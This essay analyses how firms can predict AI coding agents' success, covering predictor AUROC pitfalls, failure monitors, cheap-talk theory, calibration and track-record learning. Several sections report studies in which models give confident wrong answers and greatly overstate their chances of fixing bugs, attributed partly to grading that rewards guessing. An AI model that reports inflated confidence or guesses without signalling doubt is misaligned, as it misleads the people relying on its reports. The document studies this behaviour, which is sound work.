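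Suppose one agent succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and another at 30 percent, both attempt the same tasks, and a predictor scores each attempt only by the agent's overall success rate. The stronger agent accounts for three quarters of the successes and one eighth of the failures. If each success is paired with each failure, the success comes from the stronger agent and the failure from the weaker one in 66 percent of pairs. In another 31 percent, both attempts come from the same agent and count as ties worth half. The predictor's AUROC is 0.81, although it has no information about any task. For a firm that had already chosen one of these agents, the same predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5.

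The same effect explains why the agent's average alone gave an AUROC of 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified in the table above. The ratings from the problem statement raised the AUROC to 0.786, and that gain should be measured from 0.718, not 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer found that assigning every task its benchmark's average difficulty brought the AUROC to 0.806, even though this still doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

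They therefore prefer rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. They also adjust for differences between benchmarks, so that identifying which benchmark a task comes from doesn't improve a predictor's score. When the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, the best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.399. On benchmarks that were not in the training data, this fell to 0.225. Predicting from the length of the task description alone gave 0.086 and 0.101 respectively.

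In a variant of the test, the predictor ordered 68 percent of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60 percent on new ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its rank correlation on new benchmarks averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across benchmarks. The predictions must have been close to worthless on some new benchmarks, and a firm using them on its own queue wouldn't know in advance whether they would be that poor for its tasks.

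One of the most useful features was how uncertain small language models were about each successive word in a written analysis of the task. Generating and scoring these analyses took about 4% of the tokens needed for ten full attempts at each task, so even a weak prediction can be worthwhile, provided the firm doesn't rely on it too heavily.

A large prediction error can also point to a problem with the task. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two tasks that OpenAI had flagged in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. One left out information needed to pass its tests, and agents found it much harder than predicted. The other appeared to have leaked into training data, and agents found it easier than predicted. Two examples prove little, but when an agent keeps failing at a bug that looked easy, the firm could reasonably check the bug report and the tests before blaming the agent.

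### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Besides predicting success before the agent starts, the firm could watch the agent at work and stop an attempt that seems to be going badly. Several research groups have built such monitors and report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, suspected that the monitors were mostly recognising hard tasks.

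They give an example in which an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9, without looking at what the agent did. Its AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same rating. The predictor can help the firm decide which task to delegate, but not which attempt to stop.

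Published evaluations combine hundreds or thousands of tasks, so very few of their comparisons are between attempts at the same task. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93 percent of comparisons were between attempts that differed in task, model or both. A predictor that used only the failure rate for each pair of model and task reached an overall AUROC of 0.945 on 80,036 coding attempts, but its AUROC within a task was again 0.5.

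When the comparison was limited to attempts by the same model at the same task, the early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. These monitors included published systems and probes of a model's internal activity for signs of failure. Warning signs became clearer later in the 80,036 attempts, which came from older and weaker models. The AUROC there rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Across 17 models in another dataset, failures tended to be harder to detect in the more capable ones. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

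Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether a weak monitor could still be worth using if stopping a bad attempt saved a lot of money. They replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks each policy solved. They also simulated monitors of varying accuracy. Adding early stopping to a good method of choosing tasks helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On another dataset, even a perfect monitor made no difference at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens.

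Choosing the right tasks helped far more. With 2 million tokens for 500 tasks, a model solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 167 when it started with those that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens they required, close to the 173 possible with full knowledge of each task's success rate. Part of this advantage came from knowing the average number of tokens each task required, which a firm wouldn't know for new bugs. But the two models' success rates on individual tasks were correlated at 0.86, so a cheaper agent's failures may help predict which bugs a more expensive one will find hard.

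Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached a similar conclusion from 147,002 coding attempts. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors had an AUROC of about 0.50 within a task, which is roughly chance, even though 88 percent of the agents still at work in the largest dataset had run a test and a third had edited code. If a firm allows 75,000 tokens for a bug and stops the agent at 20,000, a new attempt has 55,000 tokens left and must explore the code again. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting.

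Restarting the attempts a monitor selected beat restarting the same number at random by up to 1.98 percentage points. Almost all the gain came from not restarting attempts at easy tasks, rather than from identifying the worse attempts at a given task. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share a researcher and one large dataset. Both also replayed old attempts instead of intervening in live ones.

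Srinivasan and colleagues, however, report that a system called FailFast–RestartSmart saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of tokens when its designers allowed it to stop 5 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. With a more aggressive setting and one particular model, it raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6 to 71.8 percent by passing the abandoned attempt's edits on to the next one. Restarting without those edits gave only 66.8 percent. The system also waits 20 steps before raising any alarm, by which time it has more evidence. A firm that wants to interrupt its agent should therefore wait longer and keep the work already done.

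For most bugs, the choice of task matters more than monitoring the attempts. On each of 82 percent of the tasks in Al-Haque and Johnson's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, so a monitor had no mix of good and bad attempts to tell apart.

### What a prediction is worth

Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks can represent the firm's queue of bugs. The agent's average success rate on them is 0.593. With the same $100 gain and $400 loss as before, delegating every bug without review would lose $104 per bug, so a firm that knew only the average would delegate nothing. If it could identify the half that the agent fixed in all five attempts, it would earn about $50 per bug, averaged over the whole queue. This estimate is a little optimistic because the agent would occasionally fail on some of those bugs. An agent that fixes a bug 87 percent of the time has an even chance of succeeding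 five times in a row.

Real predictions are less accurate. Suppose the ratings for successes and failures follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the firm correctly converts each rating into a probability of success. It then delegates a bug only when the expected value of doing so is positive. The table gives the average gain per bug in the queue, including the bugs the firm keeps.

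| AUROC of the prediction | No review available | $5 review that catches 90% of bad patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0 | $38 |
| 0.65 | $1 | $38 |
| 0.75 | $6 | $40 |
| 0.86 | $20 | $44 |
| 0.95 | $37 | $50 |

Without a review, a prediction with an AUROC of 0.65 is almost useless. The average bug has a success probability of 0.593, and a prediction this weak seldom raises that above 0.8. When the AUROC is 0.86, the firm delegates about 35 percent of the queue, and the agent fixes 91 percent of those bugs.

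Prediction matters much less when review is cheap. If a review costs $5, the firm can already earn $38 per bug by delegating the entire queue, and a prediction with an AUROC of 0.86 adds only $6. This is similar to Gans's result that seeing where the AI fails becomes less valuable once the AI is good enough to use blindly. Prediction is therefore most useful for work that is expensive to check, such as a change whose faults would appear only months later.

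The table also assumes that the firm knows how good its predictor is. Suppose the firm buys one with an AUROC of 0.86 on public benchmarks but only 0.65 on the firm's own code. If it still delegates the top-rated 35 percent of bugs without review, the agent will fix only about 73 percent of them, and the firm will lose $13 per bug in the queue, a worse result than it would have had without the predictor.

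The firm can check for this by rating its test bugs before the agent attempts them, but the check requires failures as well as successes. The earlier test of 40 bugs produced only six failures. With so few, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to tell a useful predictor from one that would lose the firm money.

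## What an agent's own estimate of success is worth

Outside predictors need results from many earlier tasks, but a firm could instead ask the coding agent how likely it is to fix a bug. Employers seldom put much weight on a job applicant's answer to such a question, because applicants want the job. An agent with no stake of its own has no reason to oversell itself, so its answer might deserve more trust.

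### Messages that cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much one side can learn from the other when sending a message takes no effort or money. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk. Spence's credentials are believable because they are harder for less able people to earn, but in cheap talk every message is equally easy for able and less able senders to send.

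Suppose a contractor knows that he is the right person for a share t of the firm's bugs, and the firm considers every value of t from 0 to 1 equally likely. The firm wants to give him exactly that share, but he wants a somewhat larger one, t + b. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the share he gets and the share that side wants. If the firm took his word for t, he would claim t + b. If it expected this and subtracted b, he would claim t + 2b, so he can't credibly report an exact number.

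He can still credibly report a range. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which one contains the truth. The firm responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. A contractor exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, so his preferred share, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each range to be longer than the one below it by 4b, and N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

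2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.05, at most three ranges fit, with boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47, so the contractor can in effect say "low", "medium" or "high". A contractor who could handle the whole queue can only say "high", and the firm will give him 73 percent of it.

| Contractor's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Firm's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
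| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root mean square difference between the share the firm chooses and the share it would choose if it knew t. When only one message is possible, the firm learns nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces a flawed proof that such equilibria exist with a correct one, so the theorem stands.

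If b is zero, any misstatement hurts the contractor as much as the firm, and reporting t exactly is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the firm ignores whatever the contractor says, so he has no reason to make it informative, and because it is uninformative, the firm is right to ignore it. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that the theory cannot rule out this "babbling" equilibrium without further assumptions. He adds that the words are arbitrary and could be replaced by the names of football teams. The meaning of an answer of "80 percent" therefore depends on what tends to happen when the contractor gives it.

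An agent with no stake has a b of zero, so its knowledge of itself, rather than any conflict of interest, limits what it can tell the firm. In the earlier queue of routine and hard bugs, honest answers let the firm earn $45 per bug if the agent can recognise the hard ones. If it can't, its honest answer is the same for every bug, and the firm earns $5 per bug.

### Exaggeration without a motive

Training can bias an agent's reports even if the agent gains nothing from the bias. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In their example, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores a similar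 model that always signals uncertainty correctly, so developers who optimise for scores will end up with models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which an open-weight model was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model had no reliable answer, but none of the answers indicated any doubt.

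Coding benchmarks that count passing patches have the same defect, since a hopeless patch scores no worse than handing the bug back. A grader could match the firm's interests by awarding one point for a correct patch and deducting four for a wrong one, so that an agent would expect to gain from guessing only when its chance of being correct is above the firm's threshold of 0.8. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because they think a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

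Their argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It applies less directly to stated probabilities, because a grader who counts correct answers ignores them and so gives the model no reason either to inflate its confidence or to report it accurately. Human raters may be what pushes stated confidence up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models developers train on those preferences inherit the bias.

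This kind of exaggeration is easier to correct than the contractor's. If the firm discounts his claims by ten points, he can add another ten. An agent with fixed weights doesn't adjust its answers in response to the discount, so the firm can measure the exaggeration and subtract it, at least until the provider changes the model.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' predictions with their results on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. Three models wrote patches, and a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. When estimating before the work, the copy could read the code and its history but not run or change anything. When estimating afterwards, it also saw the finished patch. In another version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its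 estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The figures in brackets are AUROCs. Each covers a single model's attempts, so differences in ability between models can't inflate it, though they can inflate the pooled results of outside predictors.

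All three models greatly overestimated their success, and faulty tests can't account for all of the gap. OpenAI later judged about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken, so some of the patches that failed may have been good. But even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had wrongly failed every model on all of them, the true success rates would be 65, 52 and 57 percent, still below what the models predicted after the work. Grading errors would also push the AUROCs toward 0.5, so the models may be somewhat better at ranking tasks than the table suggests.

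The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, although they used less information. None of the differences is statistically significant alone. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. But all three models show the same pattern, which is suggestive. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a copy that had seen only the task put the chance of success at 45 percent because the fix depended on an exact name it couldn't look up. A copy that saw the patch found the logic sound and put the chance at 82 percent, but the patch failed.

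Looking for bugs made the estimates less inflated. The share of failed patches that received a confidence of 70 percent or more fell from 72 to 45 percent. One of the failed patches added a new identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85 percent, but the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 percent after noticing that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out of the output. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

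A second opinion from another provider's model would have helped little. For 87 percent of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the patch would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 patches from each source, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both gave higher ratings to the model that succeeded more often, but they overrated patches from every source.

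**Confidence during the work.** Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, such as opening a file or running a test, they asked the agent how likely it was to complete the task successfully. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after the work than at the first step. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

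The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they failed. Their AUROC therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting point as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. If the firm wants to know which attempts will fail, these models' early estimates would be more useful than their late ones.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved the other way. When they asked a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to judge partial work, its average estimate of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three quarters. The true success rate was 27 percent. The estimates fell for successes and failures alike, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. It isn't clear why the direction differs between the two studies, because they used different models, tasks and prompts, and Barkan's agents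 judged their own work in progress rather than a copy's.

### What past results can correct

An overconfident agent may still give higher estimates to the tasks it is more likely to complete, or its estimates may not separate those tasks from the rest. Suppose two agents each estimate their chance of fixing a bug at 0.98 for half of a firm's bugs and 0.90 for the other half, and the firm has recorded how many of 200 past bugs each agent fixed.

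| Stated confidence | Agent A fixed | Agent B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 92 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| 0.90 | 60 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

Both agents fix 76 percent of bugs and claim 94 percent on average, so they exaggerate equally. If the firm believes either agent's estimates, it delegates everything without review and loses $20 per bug. If it replaces each estimate with the success rate observed for it, it delegates only the bugs that Agent A rates at 0.98. It gains $60 on each of these, or $30 per bug in the queue.

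The same correction turns both of Agent B's ratings into 0.76. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the firm delegates nothing and stops losing money. It still can't find the good bugs, because B's answers don't distinguish them. A correction that keeps higher ratings above lower ones leaves the AUROC unchanged, at 0.72 for Agent A and 0.5 for Agent B.

Statisticians call this kind of correction recalibration. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into observed success. Researchers measure the remaining error with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

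Kaddour and colleagues used recalibration to test whether looking for bugs added any information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by 0.11 on successful patches and 0.12 on failed ones, which is close to subtracting a constant. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model looked for bugs. Confidence fell more on failures than on successes for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.16 versus 0.08) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.18 versus 0.05), so their searches may have uncovered real faults, though the differences aren't statistically significant.

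The corrected numbers can't be very informative, even with an error of only 0.01. With an AUROC of 0.58 and an average success rate of 35 percent, roughly two thirds of them would lie between 0.29 and 0.42 if the ratings followed the bell curves used earlier. The firm would have a well-calibrated forecast for every bug, but nearly all the forecasts would be about the same.

Barkan and colleagues showed how a model can correct for its own exaggeration. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The models saw the result of each contract they accepted before deciding on the next one. They could complete half the contracts on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing, while accepting only those they could complete would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

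Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its ranking of the tasks didn't improve. GPT-4.1 changed almost nothing and earned about zero. Greater caution can raise an overconfident model's profits when its estimates already contain some information. Suppose a model estimates a 0.9 chance of success on half the contracts and completes 60 percent of them, and estimates 0.7 on the rest and completes 40 percent. It breaks even if it accepts them all, but would earn $0.10 per contract offered if it declined those it rated at 0.7.

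The experiment also suggests that the models weren't inflating their estimates to win work. Failure reduced a model's earnings in the game, so it had nothing to gain from overestimating its chances, though the money existed only in the prompt. Barkan and colleagues accept that a stated probability might not be the one that guides a model's choices, but in their data the models' decisions were roughly what a rational player with those estimates would have made.

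A firm that corrects an agent's estimates of success has to base the correction on results from tasks like the firm's own. If it subtracted 38 points from GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates because of results on SWE-bench Pro, it would estimate a 52 percent chance of success on a queue of easy bugs where the agent claims 90 percent and achieves 85. It would then keep bugs it should have delegated.

### Training agents to predict outcomes

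A developer can also reward accurate estimates during training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters attach a confidence to every action it took in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At the end of each attempt, the training method rewarded each stated confidence c with

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rule makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

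Training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But much of the improvement came from learning to report low confidence. Only 5.7 percent of the agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, and its average confidence fell from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. A program that reported 5.7 percent confidence at every step would have a calibration error near zero.

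Hathidara therefore also measured discrimination. Measured over the first three steps of an attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. A control version, which Hathidara rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format, didn't improve on either measure.

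The agent became better at recognising hard tasks, but not at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Most outside monitors also failed to tell these attempts apart. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent improved at this in the early steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

For a firm choosing tasks, the main benefit of training was getting informative estimates sooner. Before training, when set to always give its most likely answer, the agent stated exactly 50 percent at the first step on all 64 tasks in one check, so the firm couldn't use those estimates to choose between tasks. After training, the agent's first estimates, made before the game had given any feedback, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But if the firm could wait three steps and then pick the half of the tasks with the higher estimates, training wouldn't have helped, because the chosen tasks would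 have succeeded about 36 percent of the time with or without it.

In a separate experiment on recorded online-shopping tasks, training with six different rewards for accurate confidence produced AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, while similar training without one produced 0.56. The number of steps taken and the length of the output alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, so part of this gain is less useful than it looks. A firm that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way and would have to rely on the provider to do so.

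### Newer models

Providers have since released more capable successors to the models that Kaddour and Barkan tested, but these may not be better at predicting their own success. In a simpler test on 1,140 short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that every model was overconfident. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting their success, though successive Claude models did improve.

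In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the models in those studies. They gave the agents 20 problems in computer design, such as writing a rule for what a processor should keep in its fast memory. In the hardest setting, the agents had no simulator and had to predict how well a design would perform before submitting it. GPT-5.5 was the only one whose designs beat the reference designs on average, by 21 percent, but it passed only 15 percent of the checks on its performance predictions. This shows that an agent can do good work without being able to predict how good it will be. However, predicting a design's speed is a different task from estimating a chance of success, and Wang and colleagues ran each agent only once per problem and setting.

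A firm can test how well a new agent predicts its own success by recording the agent's estimate for each bug before work begins, but the test will take many bugs. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, or 0.75. Halving that uncertainty would take about 400 tasks.

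## Learning an agent's competence from its track record

A firm that already delegates bug fixes to an agent gets some evidence of the agent's competence without running a test. Each patch adds to the agent's track record, the results of its earlier work on real tasks. Economists have studied how employers learn from people's track records, mainly by following how wages change over careers.

### How results replace credentials

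The standard model of employer learning updates beliefs in the same way as Holmström's model of young managers, with a worker's credentials supplying the employer's first estimate of her productivity. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, write the rule with a single parameter, K. After x periods, the weight on her average output so far, as opposed to the first estimate, is

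xK/(1 + (x − 1)K).

K measures how informative one period is. Among workers with the same credentials, it is the share of the variation in a period's output that comes from lasting differences in productivity. K ranges from 0, when the variation is all luck and the employer never learns anything from output, to 1, when luck plays no part and a single period reveals a worker's productivity.

When K is 0.25, the weight on output is 0.25 after one period, 0.5 after three, 0.75 after nine and 0.9 after 27. Suppose the employer at first expects a worker to produce 100 per period, but her true productivity is 120. On average, the estimate reaches 110 after three periods, but takes another six to reach 115 and 18 more to reach 118.

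### Evidence from wages

Researchers can't see what an employer believes about a worker, but they can infer it from her wage. If employers compete for workers and all see the same results, each worker's wage should equal her expected productivity. Researchers also need a measure of ability that employers don't have. An American survey that began in 1979 provides one. It gave its respondents, born between 1957 and 1964, the Armed Forces Qualification Test and then followed their earnings for decades.

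Farber and Gibbons (1991), in *Learning and Wage Dynamics*, derived four predictions. First, the test scores should correlate more closely with wages as workers gain experience, because employers gradually discover the ability that the scores measure. Second, the average effect of schooling on wages should stay the same. Employers' first estimates are right on average for each level of schooling, so learning raises some graduates' pay and lowers others'. Third, the part of wages that schooling and experience don't explain should change unpredictably, because employers' current estimates already use all the available information. (Likewise, the firm's two possible estimates after a first trial, 0.76 and 0.57, average to its starting estimate of 0.7 when weighted by their probabilities.) Fourth, wage cuts should be fairly common, even among people who stay in the same job. The survey data were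 generally consistent with all four predictions.

Altonji and Pierret (2001) regressed pay on both schooling and test scores. Among people with equal scores, schooling should affect pay less over time, because employers stop using it as a stand-in for ability they can now observe. Ablay and Lange repeated the analysis with more years of data. On their fitted curves, an extra year of schooling goes with about 11.5 percent higher pay at the start of a career, falling toward 5.7 percent later. A test score one standard deviation higher goes with almost no difference in pay at first, but the difference rises toward 17 percent.

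Training could also explain why test scores matter more with experience. Abler people may gain more from it, which would produce the same pattern even if employers knew everyone's ability from the start. Farber and Gibbons concluded that a mix of employers' learning and on-the-job training was more plausible than either alone. An Italian study of apprentices that Ablay and Lange review found that those who turned out to be able received more training. This alternative largely doesn't apply to an agent with fixed weights and an unchanged scaffold, unless the scaffold stores lessons from earlier tasks.

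Lange (2007) estimated K at 0.26 for one year of work, which implies that employers' initial error halves in about three years. Later estimates vary widely.

| Workers | Years to halve the error, estimated from test scores | Estimated from schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Americans born 1957–64 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Americans born 1980–84 | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| Norwegian men born 1950–80 | 6.9 | 1.1 |

If the model were exactly right, the two estimates in each row would agree. They do for the older Americans, but in Norway one is six times the other. The estimates from schooling also vary more when Ablay and Lange change the length of the sample or the definition of experience. The conclusion that employers learn over a period of years is safer than any particular number.

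Estimates of employer learning also depend on measuring experience correctly. A 2010 study found that employers learned about high school graduates on the job but not about college graduates, and concluded that a college education reveals ability at once. Light and McGee (2014), in *Does Employer Learning Vary by Schooling Attainment?*, traced the difference to how the earlier study dated the start of a career. That study used the first interview at which someone was not enrolled in school, which could fall in a summer vacation. A 16-year-old interviewed in July 1979 might begin his "career" six years before he left college. Among the men who appear in both analyses, the earlier study's date was too early for about 35 percent of those with 16 years of schooling, but only 9 percent of those with 12. When Light and McGee dated careers from the first break from school of at least a year, they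 found as much learning about college graduates as about high school graduates.

A firm would make the same mistake if it measured an agent's track record in months rather than attempts. If an agent has been on sale for six months but has attempted only ten of the firm's database bugs, the firm has only ten attempts by which to judge how well the agent fixes them.

**How long a credential pays.** A degree that merely impresses employers raises a worker's pay only until they discover her true productivity, so the faster they learn, the less she gains from it. From this, Lange calculated that signalling accounts for at most 3 to 26 percent of the private return to schooling, for discount rates of 3 to 7 percent. With the slowest learning consistent with his data, the range was 6 to 47 percent. The calculation assumes that the cost of schooling is mostly delayed earnings.

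A later study avoided that assumption by using a Norwegian reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. It attributed about 70 percent of the return to higher productivity and the rest to signalling. Ablay and Lange write that the evidence suggests signalling accounts for at most about 25 percent, a little below the Norwegian figure, but they stress that there are few studies.

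An inflated benchmark score helps a provider only until customers' own results outweigh it. A customer that delegates thousands of bug fixes and gets quick feedback could discover the inflation in days, while one that delegates a task each month might rely on the score for years.

### Who sees the record

So far every employer has seen the same results. Economists call this public learning. Under private learning, only the current employer sees them. It can then underpay a good worker, because rivals don't know how good she is. Rivals also have reason to be cautious about hiring its workers, since the ones it is willing to lose are often the ones it knows to be poor. Ablay and Lange assume public learning because these strategic complications make it hard to model earnings over a career under private learning.

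AI agents' track records are mostly private because customers don't see one another's results. The provider can run more copies of a good agent, so a firm that finds one doesn't have to outbid rivals for it. But the firm still has little reason to publish what it has learned.

This can leave a good new agent without work. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to fix 90% or 50% of a firm's bugs, and the firm has no old bugs to test it on and no affordable way to review patches. Delegating 20 bugs will almost certainly show which kind it is, but the firm loses an average of $50 on each, or $1,000. Afterward, it gains $50 per bug if the agent is strong and stops using it otherwise, so before the trial each later bug has an expected value of $25. The trial is worthwhile only if more than 40 bugs will follow it. If ten firms have 30 later bugs each, they can expect to gain $6,500 in total by having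 one firm try the agent and share the result, but no firm can expect to gain by going first. Waiving the agent's fee wouldn't help, because the loss comes from bad patches.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais tested whether human newcomers face this problem. She hired randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and publicly rated their work, which raised their later employment. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar cite her experiment in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026) as evidence that even a small early gain in reputation can have a large long-term effect.

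### Counting an agent's successes

A bug fix either works or doesn't, so a firm can keep an agent's record as a count of successes and failures. The usual way to combine this count with a prior belief is to express the belief as imaginary earlier results, which statisticians call a Beta prior. If the firm expects a success rate of 0.7 and gives that belief the weight of ten bugs, it starts with seven imaginary successes and three imaginary failures. If the agent then fixes 36 of 40 real bugs, the estimated success rate is (7 + 36)/(10 + 40), or 0.86.

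In this example, the record gets 40/50 of the weight. In general, its share is n/(W + n), where n is the number of results and W is the number of observations the prior is worth. This is the employer-learning formula again, with K = 1/(1 + W). If K is 0.25, the prior is worth three observations. For any W, the firm has halved its initial error after W observations.

The firm can set W by looking at how agents with similar benchmark scores have done on its own bugs. If their success rates averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.14, the score counts as much as results on about ten bugs. If the standard deviation was only 0.05, the score predicts success much better and counts as much as results on about 80.

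Three features of agents make this kind of learning different from learning about people. The most obvious is speed. Chiu and colleagues note that a person usually works one or a few jobs in a year, while an agent could finish many in a month. A large company might collect thousands of results a week. With 1,000 independent bugs and a success rate of 0.85, the 95 percent interval is only 0.83 to 0.87, and the prior hardly matters. But the firm learns no faster than it finds out whether the patches work. If faults take three months to appear, the firm will learn little from a thousand patches written this week until then.

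Copies of an agent also share a record. If ten copies each fix 40 bugs, they leave a single record of 400 bugs, in which a prior worth ten bugs has about 2 percent of the weight, compared with 20 percent in the separate record of an engineer who fixes 40 bugs. The copies' results can be pooled this way only if the copies have the same model and scaffold and draw their bugs from the same queue.

An outsider can learn less from an agent's price than from a worker's wage. In the employer-learning model, a rising wage shows that employers have come to think better of a worker. But AI providers typically charge the same list price per token however satisfied the customer is, so a firm can't work out from the price how well the agent has done elsewhere.

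### When the model changes

In the employer-learning model, part of a worker's productivity never changes, so old results stay relevant. But a new model version can suddenly change an agent's success probability. Discarding the old record would waste information, since successive versions often have similar strengths, but counting old and new results equally could hide a decline.

Suppose the old version fixed 180 of 200 bugs, a rate of 0.9. After earlier updates, the firm's success rate went up about as often as down, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.05. The old record is then worth

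n/(1 + ns²/(p(1 − p)))

results from the new version, where n is 200, s is 0.05 and p is 0.9. This comes to about 30, so the firm should start the new version with 27 successes and three failures. A longer record would add little. Even an unlimited number of old results would be worth only p(1 − p)/s², or 36 new ones, because the remaining uncertainty is about the update. If updates typically changed the success rate by 0.1, the 200 old results would be worth about nine.

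The table shows the firm's estimate after the new version has attempted 20 bugs.

| Fixed by the new version | New results only | Old results discounted to 30 | All results counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

With 12 successes, the discounted estimate is below the threshold of 0.8, so the firm no longer delegates without review. If it counted all the results equally, it would continue to do so. If the new version's true success rate is 0.6, the discounted estimate falls below the threshold after about 15 bugs on average, and the equally weighted estimate after about 100. The firm loses an average of $100 on each bug in between, or $8,500 in all.

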